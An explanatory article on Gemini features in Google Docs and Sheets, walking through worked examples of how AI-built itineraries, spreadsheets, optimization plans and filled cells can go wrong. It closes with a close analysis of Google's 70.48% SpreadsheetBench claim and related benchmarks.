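Docs Live lets people create a document by talking with Gemini. Google previewed it in May and launched it for Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on September 3, announcing the launch in *Use your voice to get more done in Gmail, Docs, and Keep* (Kim, 2026). On October 21, Google began offering it to eligible business users in the Docs apps for Android and iOS, where it is on by default for anyone who has Gemini in Docs.

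Android Authority explains that a person using Docs Live talks through what they want, and Gemini organizes it into a summary, a proposal or another kind of document instead of transcribing it more or less word for word, as ordinary dictation does. Gemini can also add details from Gmail, Drive, Chat and the web. Dana could ramble about a trip to Nashville on her way to work and arrive with an itinerary that includes her hotel booking.

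Google mainly intends Docs Live for moments when typing is awkward but ideas are fresh, such as a commute or the minutes after a meeting. This seems a good use of the technology, since people often lose those ideas before they reach a keyboard. But Docs Live also makes mistakes harder to trace. Gemini could transcribe "the thirteenth" as "the thirtieth", or Dana could say the wrong day herself. In a dictated transcript, she might recognize the sentence and remember what she meant. Docs Live reorganizes what she said and mixes it with material from her files, so she may not be able to tell whether a date came from her or from an email. Checking is also more tedious on a phone, where the itinerary and the airline's email don't fit comfortably on one screen.

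### Saved instructions and skills

Since May, people have also been able to give Gemini in Docs lasting instructions, such as "Use a concise and professional tone for all my documents," so they need to repeat themselves less often. Each person can have up to 1,000 active instructions, far more than anyone is likely to remember, so an old one could shape a new document without the author realizing it. For example, if Dana once told Gemini to keep every summary to three bullet points, the summary of her trip might leave out the car.

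Skills are reusable instructions for a particular task. They replace Gems, customized versions of Gemini that Google (2025) added to the side panels of Docs and other Workspace applications in July 2025. Pathak (2026), in *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills*, argues that Gems failed because each had its own chat, which people had to find and open first. In the Gemini app, people can run a skill from any chat and combine several skills. Tokuno (2026) announced the replacement on September 30 in *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*.

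Google had already announced skills for Workspace in April. People build them in Workspace Studio, Google's tool for automating office tasks, and can share them with their team. In Kim's example, a skill compares new invoices with the latest ones in a person's inbox and points out discrepancies. By November 10, Google was rolling out custom skills in Docs, Gmail, Slides, Drive, Chat and Workspace Studio, according to GadgetBond's *Google Workspace gets custom AI skills across its apps* (2026).

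Dana could save what she learned from this trip in a skill that tells Gemini to look for schedule changes after every flight confirmation, use the most recent email for each booking, and list any night without a hotel. Then she wouldn't have to remember these checks for her next itinerary. Gemini could still miss an email or fail to follow an instruction, so she would still need to look at the flight details herself.

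Everyone who uses a shared skill gets its mistakes as well as its benefits. If a travel coordinator shares a good one, everyone in the office gets the extra checks. But if the skill has Gemini take flight times from the original confirmation, any colleague whose flight has moved could get the wrong date.

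## Building and editing spreadsheets in Sheets

Since March, Gemini has been able to build a whole spreadsheet from one prompt, or make many changes to an existing one. Mistakes spread more easily in a spreadsheet than in a document, because every formula that uses a wrong number produces another wrong number. A wrong date in Dana's itinerary affects only the lines that repeat it.

Google's main example is a small business that needs a quick view of last year's finances. In Kim's version, the owner asks for a profit-and-loss dashboard based on past service incidents (records of jobs) and rate cards (price lists for different kinds of work). A profit-and-loss statement subtracts costs from revenue, and a dashboard puts the main figures and charts on one page. Suppose the owner is Ruth, who runs an appliance repair company.

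### From the request to the finished spreadsheet

When a user opens Sheets on a computer, the side panel opens with a tool called Build. According to Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets*, the user types a request there and can add sources. Gemini may ask a clarifying question, such as whether "last year" means the calendar year or the tax year. It then gives the user a plan and an outline of the spreadsheet to review.

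Google's announcements differ on when Gemini gathers the data. In March, Kim wrote that Gemini retrieves the details after the user approves the plan. In its April 22 release, Google (2026) wrote that Gemini gathers the data before the plan. Gemini may search at both points. According to a course by the training company Codefinity, Gemini may also ask the user to approve its sources before it creates the spreadsheet.

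Ruth's plan might have four tabs: jobs, rates, costs and the dashboard. She should check the costs first, because service records and rate cards show what she charged but not what she paid for wages, parts and rent. If the plan leaves out costs, the dashboard may present revenue as profit. If it includes them, she should ask which files they will come from. Either problem is much easier to fix in the plan than in a finished spreadsheet full of formulas.

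Gemini may still miss some of her records, so she should compare the number of jobs in each month with her invoices once the spreadsheet is finished.

If she doesn't like what Gemini is doing, she can press the stop button or restart the process with a new prompt. Otherwise, Gemini fills in the tables and writes formulas for revenue, costs and profit. It can also make a pivot table, which groups the rows of a long list and summarizes each group. This could turn 900 jobs into twelve monthly totals, with a column for each type of repair. Charts on the dashboard display those totals.

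### Live formulas and pasted values

A cell can contain a formula or a plain value, and the two look the same in the sheet. Suppose three of Ruth's jobs took 3, 2 and 5 hours at $80 an hour, for a total of $800. If the total is a formula, such as `=SUM(C2:C4)`, she can click the cell, see which cells it adds up, and trace each one back to its hours and rate. If Gemini entered 800 instead, the cell doesn't show where the number came from. It could be the result of a calculation, a figure from an old email or a guess.

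A formula also updates when the data changes. If Ruth corrects the last job from 5 hours to 6, the formula's result rises to $880, but a pasted total stays at $800.

Formulas still depend on values that someone typed or Gemini fetched. Ruth can see that the sheet subtracts $600 for costs, but not which email or invoice the $600 came from. The side panel can list Gemini's sources, as in Docs. But the conversation history disappears when the user reloads the browser or reopens the spreadsheet, according to Google's general help page for Gemini in Sheets. Ruth could ask Gemini to add a column to the costs table that names the source of each amount, then check a few amounts against their sources.

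A live formula can also use the wrong cell. Ruth's rate card has $80 an hour for standard repairs in cell B2, $120 for emergencies in B3 and $50 for inspections in B4. All three jobs were standard repairs, so every row should use B2. When someone copies a formula down a column, Sheets moves its cell references down too, unless dollar signs hold them in place. Without the dollar signs, the second job gets the emergency rate and the third gets the inspection rate:

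| Row | Hours | Correct formula | Revenue | Wrong formula | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | `=B2*Rates!$B$2` | $240 | `=B2*Rates!B2` | $240 |
| 3 | 2 | `=B3*Rates!$B$2` | $160 | `=B3*Rates!B3` | $240 |
| 4 | 5 | `=B4*Rates!$B$2` | $400 | `=B4*Rates!B4` | $250 |
| Total | 10 | | $800 | | $730 |

With costs of $600, Ruth's profit falls from $200 to $130. The monthly total, the yearly total and any forecast based on them are wrong too, even if their own formulas are correct. The first row is right in both versions, so someone who checks only that row will miss the mistake.

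Sheets displays an error message when a formula can't produce a result, for example because it divides by zero. Clicking "Fix" then has Gemini review the formula, according to a Google help page for people in its Workspace Experiments program. The button doesn't help Ruth, because the wrong rate produces an ordinary number instead of an error. She could instead work out a row from the middle of the table by hand, or change the standard rate and see whether every standard job changes with it.

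Correcting the table may not correct a chart made from it. When a user asks for a chart in the side panel and inserts it, Sheets puts it on a new tab with its own data, and the chart doesn't update when the original table changes. The user can edit the chart, whereas in early 2025 people inserted Gemini's charts as static images, according to Engadget's *Gemini can now do more complex data analysis in Google Sheets*. Google doesn't say in its instructions for Build whether Build's charts update with the table, so Ruth can check by changing a number in the jobs table and seeing whether the dashboard updates.

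### Editing an existing spreadsheet

Editing an existing spreadsheet with Gemini is riskier than building a new one, because the existing one may hold years of records, and formulas on other tabs may depend on the rows that Gemini changes.

In one of Google's editing examples, Gemini adds scorecards and bar charts above a table of sales and inventory data. If Gemini inserts rows to make space, Sheets updates ordinary formulas to match, but a script written for data that starts in row 2 could fail.

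For smaller edits, Gemini shows a card that describes the proposed action, and the user clicks "Apply". An "Undo" button then appears, but it works only until the user makes further changes, so Ruth should inspect each edit before changing anything else. She can also choose which tabs Gemini uses, which helps when a file contains this year's prices and last year's.

Some edits require judgment. In one of Google's sample prompts, Gemini deletes every row whose notes show that a seller moved to a new team. A note such as "might move in May" is ambiguous, and deleting the row would also remove that person's sales from the totals. It's safer to ask Gemini to highlight the rows first and delete them after checking.

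Google also suggests the prompt "Update my budget based on last year's revenue." If Ruth's revenue grew by 10%, her spending on parts might grow by about as much, but her rent probably won't. Unless she specifies how to adjust each line, she should check how Gemini's plan handles it. She should also review the results, because Google reports a 70.48% success rate on SpreadsheetBench, a public test of spreadsheet editing.

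When building and editing became generally available, they worked only in English and in the United States. In June, Google (2026) added other languages, including Spanish. Google recommends converting Excel files to the Sheets format first. It also limits how much each person can use the feature.

The Sheets app for Android got some of Gemini's features in September. It can summarize a table, answer questions about it and make charts, but people still need the web version to generate formulas or do advanced formatting (Sood, 2026, *Gemini in Google Sheets is making spreadsheets less painful on Android*). The Japanese blog Jetstream reported that by November 7, people could also create a spreadsheet, insert rows and columns and update formulas from the separate Gemini app (石井, 2026, *Gemini「アプリ連携」Google スプレッドシート追加*).

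### Finding the best plan

Ruth can use her formulas to calculate how much a particular work schedule would earn. To find the schedule that earns the most, she needs optimization, which Google added to Gemini in Sheets in March. The user describes a goal and some rules in the side panel. In Kim's example, a business wants the most profitable weekly staff schedule, given who is available and what skills each job requires.

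A solver, the program that searches for the best answer, can't work directly from a request like this. It needs three things:

- variables, the quantities it may change, such as the number of shifts
- an objective, the quantity to make as large or as small as possible, such as profit
- constraints, the rules that every acceptable plan must meet

In one of Google's sample prompts, a user asks Gemini to minimize spending on suppliers while ordering 1,000 units, with no more than 40% from any one supplier. The variables are the quantities ordered from each supplier, and the objective is the total cost. The constraints are that the quantities add up to 1,000 and that none exceeds 400. With only two suppliers, the problem has no solution, because they could provide at most 800 units. A solver can prove this, whereas a language model working alone might produce a plausible split that breaks one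 of the constraints.

People could already use solvers in Sheets through add-ons, but they had to set up the problem themselves. In SolveSheet, for example, users choose an objective, the cells that may change and the constraints, as they do in Excel's Solver. Gemini sets up the problem for them, so people who don't know what a constraint is can use a solver.

Google says little about how this works beyond describing the feature as "powered by research from Google DeepMind and Google Research OR-Tools". DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory, and OR-Tools is its open-source optimization software. The add-on OpenSolver already uses Glop, a solver from Google's operations research team. Presumably a Gemini model translates the user's request into a formal problem and OR-Tools solves it, but Google doesn't confirm this or report how often the translation is correct.

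Outside researchers have published more about that translation. The NL4Opt competition, held at the NeurIPS 2022 machine learning conference, divided it into two tasks. Programs first labeled the parts of a word problem, such as its objective and limits, then turned the labeled text into a formal problem. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2023) describes a system that uses a language model to write the formal problem and the solver code, debug the code and check the solutions. Such checks can find code that crashes or breaks a known rule, but they are less likely to find a rule that the model overlooked, because the model may leave it out of the checks too.

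### What happens when a rule goes missing

Suppose Ruth is planning a day with x shifts for trained technicians and y shifts for trainees. A trained shift earns $90 and a trainee shift earns $50. She can run at most six shifts in total, and at most four can be trained shifts. Each trainee needs a trained technician as a supervisor, so y may not exceed x. The formal problem is:

Maximize 90x + 50y, subject to:

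- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≤ 4
- y ≤ x
- x and y are whole numbers and at least 0

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. Every extra trainee shift adds $50, so the best choice for each x is the largest y the rules allow.

| Trained shifts (x) | Most trainee shifts (y) | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | 1 | $140 |
| 2 | 2 | $280 |
| 3 | 3 | $420 |
| 4 | 2 | $460 |

The best plan is four trained shifts and two trainee shifts, which earn $460. If a technician calls in sick and only three trained shifts are possible, the best plan is three of each, which earn $420. Ruth can replace the lost trained shift with a trainee shift, so she loses $40 instead of $90.

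Now suppose Gemini leaves out one of her rules when it sets up the original problem:

| Missing rule | Solver's plan | Earnings | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 6 shifts | x = 4, y = 4 | $560 | Ruth can't run eight shifts |
| At most 4 trained shifts | x = 6, y = 0 | $540 | She has only four trained shifts |
| No more trainee shifts than trained shifts | x = 4, y = 2 | $460 | None on this day |

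In each case, the solver correctly solves the problem it receives, but that problem is different from Ruth's. The wrong plans also look more profitable than the right one. This happens because removing a rule never eliminates any plans, so the best result either improves or stays the same. An unexpectedly good answer is therefore a reason to look for a missing rule.

The third omission is the hardest to catch because the answer is still right, and the mistake appears only when circumstances change. If Ruth later has just two trained shifts available, the correct plan is two trained shifts and two trainee shifts, for $280. Without the supervision rule, the solver chooses four trainee shifts instead of two, for $380, which leaves two trainees without a supervisor.

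Ruth can reduce this risk by asking Gemini to list the variables, the objective and every constraint, then comparing them with her own list. She can also write formulas that test the finished schedule, such as one that checks whether y is at most x. These formulas catch a broken rule even if Gemini left it out of the problem, but not if Ruth forgot the rule herself.

Some requests are too vague to have one correct translation. Kim's example asks Gemini to maximize profit "while balancing staff availability and required skills". Availability could be a strict limit or a preference that the business would override for enough money. The problem given to the solver must specify which, and the two versions can produce very different schedules.

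### Sheets canvas

Kim announced Sheets canvas in April, and Google launched it in August. A canvas is a small interactive application that Gemini builds from a prompt so people can view and change spreadsheet data. Google's *Use Sheets canvas to visualize data in custom, interactive mini-apps* (2026) gives the examples of a dashboard, a whiteboard with sticky notes and a kanban board, which shows tasks as cards in columns such as "To do" and "Done".

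Ruth could use a kanban board to track her repairs. When she drags a washing machine from "Waiting for parts" to "Done", Sheets changes the status in the underlying table. If a technician changes the status in the table, the card moves on the board. Ruth can adjust the layout with further prompts, and the canvas has the same sharing settings as the spreadsheet. According to Google's *Create a Sheets canvas*, only people who can edit the spreadsheet can change data through the canvas.

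This is more useful than a picture of the data, but it makes accidental changes easier. If Ruth's revenue formula counts only jobs marked "Done", dragging one card to the wrong column changes her calculated profit.

A canvas can use data from only one tab. Ruth's jobs, rates and costs are on three, so she would first need to put the figures for a profit dashboard on one tab. She can click "View data" to see the underlying data, but Google doesn't describe a way to see how the canvas calculates a total. If the canvas adds up revenue itself, she can't click the result to read a formula, as she could in a cell, but she can calculate the same total in the sheet and compare the two.

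Birnbaum (2026) writes in *Turn your data into action* that canvases use the Gemini 3.8 Flash model and suggests six uses for them. One is a financial forecast in which a team can change assumptions and see the effect at once, without altering or breaking the underlying formulas. But if a colleague tests a 20% price increase and the canvas writes the new price to the sheet, everyone else's forecast changes too, even though the formulas are intact. Birnbaum doesn't say whether such experiments stay within the canvas, so it is safer to try one on a copy first.

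At launch, canvases worked only on the web and in English. They may also be unavailable if a tab contains too much data, if the file is outside Drive, or if the owner has disabled downloading, copying or printing.

### Questions about BigQuery data

Large companies often keep their sales records in a database because they have too many for a spreadsheet. BigQuery is Google's service for storing and analyzing such data. *From petabytes to predictions* (Parekh and Gagliano, 2026) explains that employees often export some of the data to a file and open the file in Sheets, which leaves the company with several versions of the same data.

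Connected Sheets, an older feature, links a spreadsheet to BigQuery. According to Google's help page, it runs queries on request or on a schedule and saves the results in the spreadsheet. The raw data stays in BigQuery, and people can see only the data they have permission to see.

In February, Google added forecasting to Connected Sheets. Google's *Forecast data in Connected Sheets using BigQuery ML and TimesFM* (2026) says that people can predict sales or demand without writing code or training their own model. TimesFM is a Google model already trained on billions of real data points. It can continue a seasonal pattern in past sales, but it can't predict from past sales alone that a large customer is about to leave.

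On October 19, Google began letting people ask Gemini questions about BigQuery data in the Sheets side panel. HelenTech's *Google スプレッドシート、BigQuery のデータを Gemini で自然言語分析できる機能を発表* (2026) gives the example of asking for last quarter's total sales in the Northeast. The user can then ask how that compares with the same quarter a year earlier and which products contributed to the increase. Gemini runs these queries on the full dataset, not just the rows visible in the sheet.

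People can also request a whole report, such as a quarterly review with sales by region, monthly trends and the ten best-selling products. As with Build, Gemini first presents a plan for the user to review. It then creates a new tab with formulas, pivot tables and charts that stay connected to BigQuery and can refresh on a schedule. These charts should therefore avoid the problem with Ruth's chart, which could keep showing $730 after she corrected the table.

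Google promotes the feature partly as a way to reduce one-off requests for reports and data. But the specialists who handle these requests often know what the data means, such as whether "total sales" includes orders that customers later returned, or whether "the Northeast" refers to where the customer lives or where the store is. A query can cover all five million rows and still use the wrong definition, and a scheduled refresh will then repeat the error with new data. Before a team relies on a report, someone who knows the database should check which columns, dates and filters it uses.

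## What the 70.48% spreadsheet score measures

When Google launched the new Sheets features on March 10, it wrote that Gemini in Sheets had achieved a 70.48% success rate on "the full SpreadsheetBench dataset", and that it "not only exceeds competitors but nears human expert ability". Kim made the same claim in the launch post for businesses, and Google repeated it in April.

The 70.48% figure is a score on a fixed set of editing tasks, so it doesn't mean that seven in ten of the spreadsheets people request from Gemini will be right. None of the tasks involves searching an inbox for records, which Ruth's profit dashboard requires.

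### Where the tasks come from

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the *SpreadsheetBench* test from questions posted on four Excel websites: ExcelForum, MrExcel, ExcelGuru and Chandoo. They kept 912 questions that came with a spreadsheet and had an accepted solution, and left out questions about buttons, forms and other software features. OpenAI's GPT-4 condensed each discussion into one instruction, and human annotators corrected the result. The instructions average 86 words, partly because forum users explain what they have already tried.

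The files are as untidy as real spreadsheets. More than a third have several tables, and over 40% have tables with missing, incomplete or nested headings. But about 80% have fewer than 50 rows.

For each task, a system receives the instruction, a spreadsheet and the location of the cells where the answer belongs, and must return the edited spreadsheet. In the original experiments, most of the language models wrote a short Python program to make the edits, which the researchers then ran on the file.

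Models may have read the original forum threads during training, so the annotators also changed the data and moved some tables to make memorized answers less useful. But the benchmark has been public since 2024, so newer models could have seen the altered versions too.

### One task, worked through

In one published task, column A lists twelve names such as "2014_09_D2_Reminder_EN". Column D lists the month numbers 01 to 12, and column E the matching abbreviations, JAN to DEC. The user wants the right month next to each name, in cells B3 to B14. For the name above, the answer is SEP.

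The instruction is to look for a month number in "any part" of the name, but "2014" contains 01. A formula that stops at the first match therefore returns JAN in every row. A formula that takes the last match in the list gets all twelve rows right. In the September row, for example, it finds 01 and then 09, and returns SEP.

But that formula works only because of the year. If a name began with 2012, it would find 12 as well and return DEC. Reading the two digits after the first underscore works for both years:

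| Method | 2014_09_D2_Reminder_EN | 2012_09_D2_Reminder_EN (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| First matching number | JAN | JAN |
| Last matching number | SEP | DEC |
| Two digits after the first underscore | SEP | SEP |

Ma and colleagues use extra test files to catch answers that work on only one spreadsheet. For most tasks, annotators made two altered copies of the original, bringing the total to 2,729 files. They looked for awkward cases, such as a cell that should stay empty when its input is empty. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated the empty input as zero and produced a wrong number.

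Testing on these files shows whether a solution is too narrow only if the same solution has to work on all of them. An assistant like Gemini in Sheets can instead edit each file separately. If Google ran the test that way, Gemini could have typed the correct months into all three without writing a general formula.

### Partial and strict scores

A file passes only if every cell in the answer area matches the expected value. Ma and colleagues then calculate two scores. The soft score gives partial credit, so a system that passes two of a task's three files gets two-thirds of a point. The hard score gives a point only if all the files pass.

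Suppose a system attempts three tasks with three files each, and passes three files on one task, two on another and none on the last. Its soft score is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 56%. Its hard score is 1/3, or about 33%.

The researchers checked the automatic grading on 50 tasks that GPT-4o had attempted. None of the files that passed were wrong, but 3.8% of those that failed were right. In the examples they give, the program produced the correct answer but added something extra, such as a row of headings.

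### How close the score is to human experts

For the human score, Ma and colleagues hired four Excel experts as annotators and gave them 50 of the tasks, each with three files. The experts had to write formulas or code in VBA, Excel's programming language, instead of typing in the answers. The work took less than a day. They scored 71.33% with partial credit, or 107 of 150 files, and 62% under the strict rule, or 31 of 50 tasks.

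"Human expert ability" refers to the work of four people on 50 tasks. Experts with more time might have scored higher, so it isn't an upper limit on what people can do.

Gemini's score is 0.85 points below the experts' partial-credit score. Whether that gap means anything depends on how much the scores would change with a different set of similar tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

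1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% margin of error for Gemini's score is 1.96 × √(0.7048 × 0.2952 / 912), or about plus or minus 3 percentage points. For the experts, who attempted only 50 tasks, it is about 12.5 points. Partial credit can make these margins somewhat smaller, but not nearly enough to make the 0.85-point gap between the two scores meaningful. Gemini could be clearly better or clearly worse than these experts at such tasks.

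If Google used the strict rule, the experts' comparable score is 62%, and Gemini is 8.5 points ahead. Even that gap is within the experts' margin of error. Gemini's score on the same 50 tasks would be a fairer comparison, but Google's announcements don't include it.

### What Google left out

Google didn't disclose which scoring rule it used, which Gemini model it tested, how many times it ran the test or whether it gave Gemini the answer locations. Microsoft disclosed more when it reported that Agent Mode, a version of Copilot in Excel, scored 57.2% across all 912 tasks. It described how the agent edited the files and said it used the benchmark's own grading script. It also said it supplied answer locations when it tested rival products by hand.

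Google's wording suggests that the 70.48% score includes partial credit. If it were a strict score, it would be well above the experts' 62%, and Google would probably have advertised that Gemini beat them.

No whole number of correct answers out of 912 tasks gives 70.48%, since 642 would give 70.39% and 643 would give 70.50%. Partial credit or an average over several runs could explain the score. Partial credit in a single run doesn't quite fit, because with at most three files per task, the closest possible scores round to 70.47% and 70.49%. An average over several runs seems likely, unless Google rounded down.

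A screenshot caption in Lee's *RIP VLOOKUP* describes Google's score as "verified" on the benchmark's public leaderboard on March 10. According to the website of Ma and colleagues, this label means that the benchmark's team ran the test itself, using access that the company provided. This is some evidence that the score doesn't rest only on Google's own testing, which makes it more credible, but it doesn't establish that the tested system was identical to the one in people's Sheets.

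### Other systems' scores on the full set

In 2024, Ma and colleagues tested Copilot in Excel on a sample of 50 tasks, and it got 20% right. Scores on the full set then rose quickly. The October 2025 figures below come from a leaderboard published by Shortcut, which sells a spreadsheet assistant and ranked first at the time.

| System | Score on all 912 tasks | Date of standing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 35.3% | October 2025 |
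| Claude Opus 4.1 with file editing | 42.9% | October 2025 |
| ChatGPT Agent with Excel files | 45.5% | October 2025 |
| Copilot in Excel, Agent Mode | 57.2% | October 2025 |
| Shortcut | 59.25% | October 2025 |
| Best reported score | 68.9% | December 2025 |
| Gemini in Sheets | 70.48% | March 2026 |
| WPS AI | 73.46% | June 2026 |

The December figure is from Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025). Google's claim to be ahead in March was accurate by these numbers, but its lead over the December record was only 1.6 points.

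Google held first place for about three months. WPS AI, made by the Chinese company Kingsoft Office, took the lead on June 16, according to 齐鲁晚报's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单，首次超越人类专家水平* (2026). The newspaper reported that this was the first time a system had passed the human experts. But WPS AI leads them by about 2 points, so this claim has the same weakness as Google's.

A system's rank can also change a lot from one test to another. Copilot was second on SpreadsheetBench in October 2025, but it came almost last in separate tests that the researcher Simon Thorne described that month in *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW. The tests may have used different versions of Copilot. Thorne found that Gemini had improved greatly, but that even the best models got only about two-thirds of the tasks right.

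### The verified subset

Many of the original 912 tasks were hard to grade fairly. In late 2025, Shortcut and the SpreadsheetBench team reviewed all of them. They removed 216 because the instructions had several reasonable answers or because a program couldn't check the result. They corrected another 382, including 93 files of expected answers. The SpreadsheetBench team then dropped 296 tasks as too easy, leaving a subset of 400 called SpreadsheetBench Verified. The "verified" label on Google's score is unrelated to this subset, since that score was for the full set.

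Gemini missed about 30% of the available points in Google's result. Given the review's findings, some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable, so the score is a poor estimate of how often Gemini makes mistakes, even on this kind of task.

Scores on the 400 tasks are much higher than Gemini's 70.48%. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* puts the company's Excel assistant second, behind Tetra-Beta-2 from DealGlass at 94.25%. These scores don't show that either product is 20 points better than Gemini, because the tasks are different.

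Even after the review, some answers are open to dispute. GPT for Work argued that 19 of its 30 misses were defensible. In one case, the instruction asked for both a whole-number percentage, as in "67% WIN RATE", and two decimals. The assistant followed the example, but the expected answer was 66.67%. The company has an interest in excusing its own mistakes, and the benchmark's team accepted four of the 21 corrections it proposed.

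Chance also affects the scores. In *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, Sigurðarson (2026) describes running the same assistant five times on the same 100 tasks. The assistant passed twelve of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others, even with settings meant to make the model's output as predictable as possible. Sigurðarson, whose company GRID scored 91.25% on the verified subset, concludes that differences of a point or two are mostly luck. Google's 1.6-point lead in March falls in that range.

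### A harder successor

The tasks in the original test are mostly isolated edits. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) introduces 321 longer ones, mostly from finance and accounting. The average workbook has about 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to nearly 600 cells. Systems have to complete financial models, fill in templates, make charts and find errors without being told where they are.

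The researchers tested eight models with the same tools. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 34.89%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 26.79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 23.68%. On the 297 tasks without charts, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71% of the required cells right on average but completed only 66 without a mistake, and a mostly correct spreadsheet can still fail.

Debugging was the hardest part. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully repaired 7 of 100 workbooks. In tasks with the same type of error as Ruth's missing dollar signs, the model corrected only about 23% of the cells that needed changing.

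Some failures came from ignoring how a workbook was organized. In a banking model, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote textbook-correct formulas that pointed to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the required cells were right.

These results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the researchers' own setup, not for Gemini in Sheets. The researchers also tested four finished spreadsheet products by hand on 30 difficult tasks, but Google's wasn't among them. The best, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%. The models date from early 2026, and Google already uses the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash for canvases. Scores have risen since then. In September, *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (张, 2026) reported that WPS AI had reached 50.86%.

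### What the score leaves out

In SpreadsheetBench, the necessary data is already in the file, so the score doesn't measure how well Gemini finds Ruth's records. Gemini could edit spreadsheets perfectly and still miss a month of repairs because it never found the file that lists them.

The test also leaves out most of what makes a dashboard readable. Grading compares cell values, so it doesn't check whether a chart has a sensible scale or the most important number is easy to find. Shortcut notes that grading doesn't assess formula quality either. If the expected total is $800, a pasted 800 passes just as a formula that calculates it does.

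Each instruction is supposed to contain everything the system needs, but Ruth might not mention that she never counts deposits as revenue. A good assistant would ask about this or infer it from her earlier spreadsheets. A newer test, *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets*, covers part of this skill by using 52 real workbooks to measure how well a system predicts what a person will do next. The paper estimates that 68% of these actions are predictable from context, and current systems do considerably worse.

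Finally, the score counts all mistakes equally. A wrong month label lowers it as much as a wrong profit figure, and a system gains nothing by leaving a cell blank and noting that the answer is uncertain. If Gemini reports that it couldn't find the rent payments, Ruth can look for them herself, but if it leaves them out without telling her, she may see a healthy profit and hire a technician she can't afford.

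## Filling table cells with generated data

Fill with Gemini fills empty cells in an existing table, whereas Build designs a whole spreadsheet. In Kim's example, a business with a long list of customer feedback adds columns headed "Praise or Complaint?" and "Suggested Response", and Gemini labels each message and drafts a reply.

Suppose the marketing manager at the clothing company has 500 such messages in column B. Google (2026) described two ways to start when it released the feature more widely in April. If a column has at least one completed cell, she can drag down from it, and Gemini infers the task from the rest of the table. If the cells are empty, she can select them and type a prompt. Kim's example suggests headings alone are enough, but Google doesn't specify whether a heading counts as a completed cell.

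One completed cell is not much to go on. Google asks for more in enhanced Smart Fill, a related feature that offers entries while a person types. According to Google's help page, it needs at least three example rows with two different values. If the manager's only example is a message labeled "Praise", Gemini has to guess how she wants to treat a message that contains both praise and a complaint. These invented results show what could go wrong:

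| Message | Praise or Complaint? | Suggested Response |
|---|---|---|
| The coat is warm and looks great. | Praise | Thank you! We're glad you like it. |
| Lovely coat, but it came two weeks late. | Praise | We're sorry about the delay. We have refunded your delivery fee. |
| Great, another coat that doesn't fit. | Praise | We're so happy you love it! |

The second label is debatable, and a prompt could settle it: "Label a message as a complaint if it mentions any problem." The third is wrong because Gemini missed the sarcasm. The second reply is the most expensive mistake because it refers to a refund that nobody has issued.

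That mistake has a simple cause. Fill with Gemini is an entry point to the AI function, as Google's *Fill with Gemini in Sheets now available in 11 additional languages* (2026) explains. The manager could get similar labels by typing the formula herself:

`=AI("Classify this message as praise or a complaint.", B2)`

According to Google's help page, the AI function uses the prompt, the cells referenced in the formula and, if needed, the web. It can't read the whole spreadsheet or other files in Drive. A message is usually enough for a label, but a reply may also depend on the refund policy and the order's status. The manager can put those in columns C and D and change the range to `B2:D2`. She should still read each reply before sending it.

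### Labels, summaries and facts from the web

Labels are the easiest results to check, because the evidence is in the same row. Reading all 500 messages would use up much of the time the manager hoped to save, but she can check a random sample. If she checks 60 labels and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of finding no mistakes would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%.

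Sampling works poorly when the important label is rare. If only 10 of the 500 messages are complaints, Gemini could miss all of them and still get 98% of the labels right. A sample of 60 would include only about one of the ten. If the table also has star ratings, the manager could find missed complaints much faster by looking for one-star messages labeled "Praise".

Gemini can also word the same label differently from cell to cell. If it writes "Negative" in some cells and "Complaint" in others, a formula that counts "Complaint" gives too low a total. The manager can check for this by counting the two intended labels and seeing whether they add up to 500, but this won't detect a message with the wrong label.

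Summaries are harder to check because they can be accurate and still leave out what matters. Suppose a customer writes that the coat is warm, the color is perfect and the zipper cut her son's hand. "Likes the coat but had a problem with the zipper" is a fair one-sentence summary, but a manager who reads only the summaries won't learn that a child got hurt. The manager can't tell from the summary that anything is missing without reading the original.

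For a long list, it's better to decide in advance which details must not get lost. The manager could add a column headed "Does the customer mention an injury?", which turns part of the summary into a label she can check. She could also search the original messages for words such as "hurt" and "cut". Neither method finds problems she didn't think of, so she should also read some full messages, especially long ones, because a one-sentence summary leaves out the most from those.

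When Gemini fills a cell with a fact from the web, the row doesn't contain the evidence for it. One of Google's sample prompts asks for the current capital of Kazakhstan. The country renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022, so a page from 2021 gives an outdated answer.

Another sample prompt asks for the population of each capital city in a list. The column could be misleading even if every number is correct. One source may count only people within the city limits while another includes the suburbs, or one may use a 2020 census and another a 2025 estimate. Ranking the cities by these numbers could then give the wrong order. A better prompt specifies the year and the boundary, and a second column can record the year each source uses, but someone still has to open the sources to check the result.

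Web facts also go out of date without any warning in the cell. The out-of-date mark that Google described in 2025 appears when the prompt or its cells change, not when a website changes. Google suggested using the function for the daily box office schedule of new movies, but yesterday's schedule presumably stays in the cell until someone refreshes it.

Sheets may not show a warning to refresh a result even when the change is inside the spreadsheet. This happens when people join a cell's contents to the prompt with "&", for example to combine two columns that aren't next to each other, and those contents later change. Listing the cells as a range after the prompt avoids this.

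### From 200 cells to 3,000

The AI function could search the web, and its limit had risen from the original 200 cells to 350, before Google's help page had instructions for Fill with Gemini. By July 2026, both features were available in 19 languages.

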